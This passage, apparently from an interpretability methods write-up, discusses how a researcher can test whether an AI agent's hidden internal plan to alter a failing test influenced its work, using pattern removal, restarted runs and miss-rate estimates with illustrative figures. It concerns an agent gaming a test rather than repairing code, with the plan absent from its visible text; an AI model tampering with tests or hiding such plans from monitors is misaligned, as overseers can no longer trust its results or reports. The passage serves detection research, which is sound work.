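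The 90 runs in which only the internal activity points to the plan are the hardest to interpret. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer, but the agent never carried out the plan to alter the test, so removing that plan would probably leave the repair unchanged. The researcher needs to look for another effect the plan should have. For instance, an agent deciding whether to change the test has a reason to check the specification.

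The researcher could restart these runs just before that point. Suppose the agent opens the specification in 60% of the restarted runs when nothing is removed, in 25% when the researcher removes the pattern for altering the test, and in 58% when she removes an unrelated pattern. The plan to alter the test would then have been influencing the agent's work, although no text mentioned it. If the figure stayed near 60% throughout, the detector may have found only an association with the failing test. Strengthening the pattern until the agent alters the test would be less informative, because it would show that the pattern can cause the action but not that it influenced the original run.

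To interpret the 831 runs with no sign of the plan, the researcher can apply the same three methods to runs in which the agent did alter the test. If the methods miss the plan in 20 of 100 such runs, they could easily have missed it in some of the 831 as well. A plan the agent rejected at once may be even harder to detect than one it carried out, so the methods could miss more than 20% of rejected plans.
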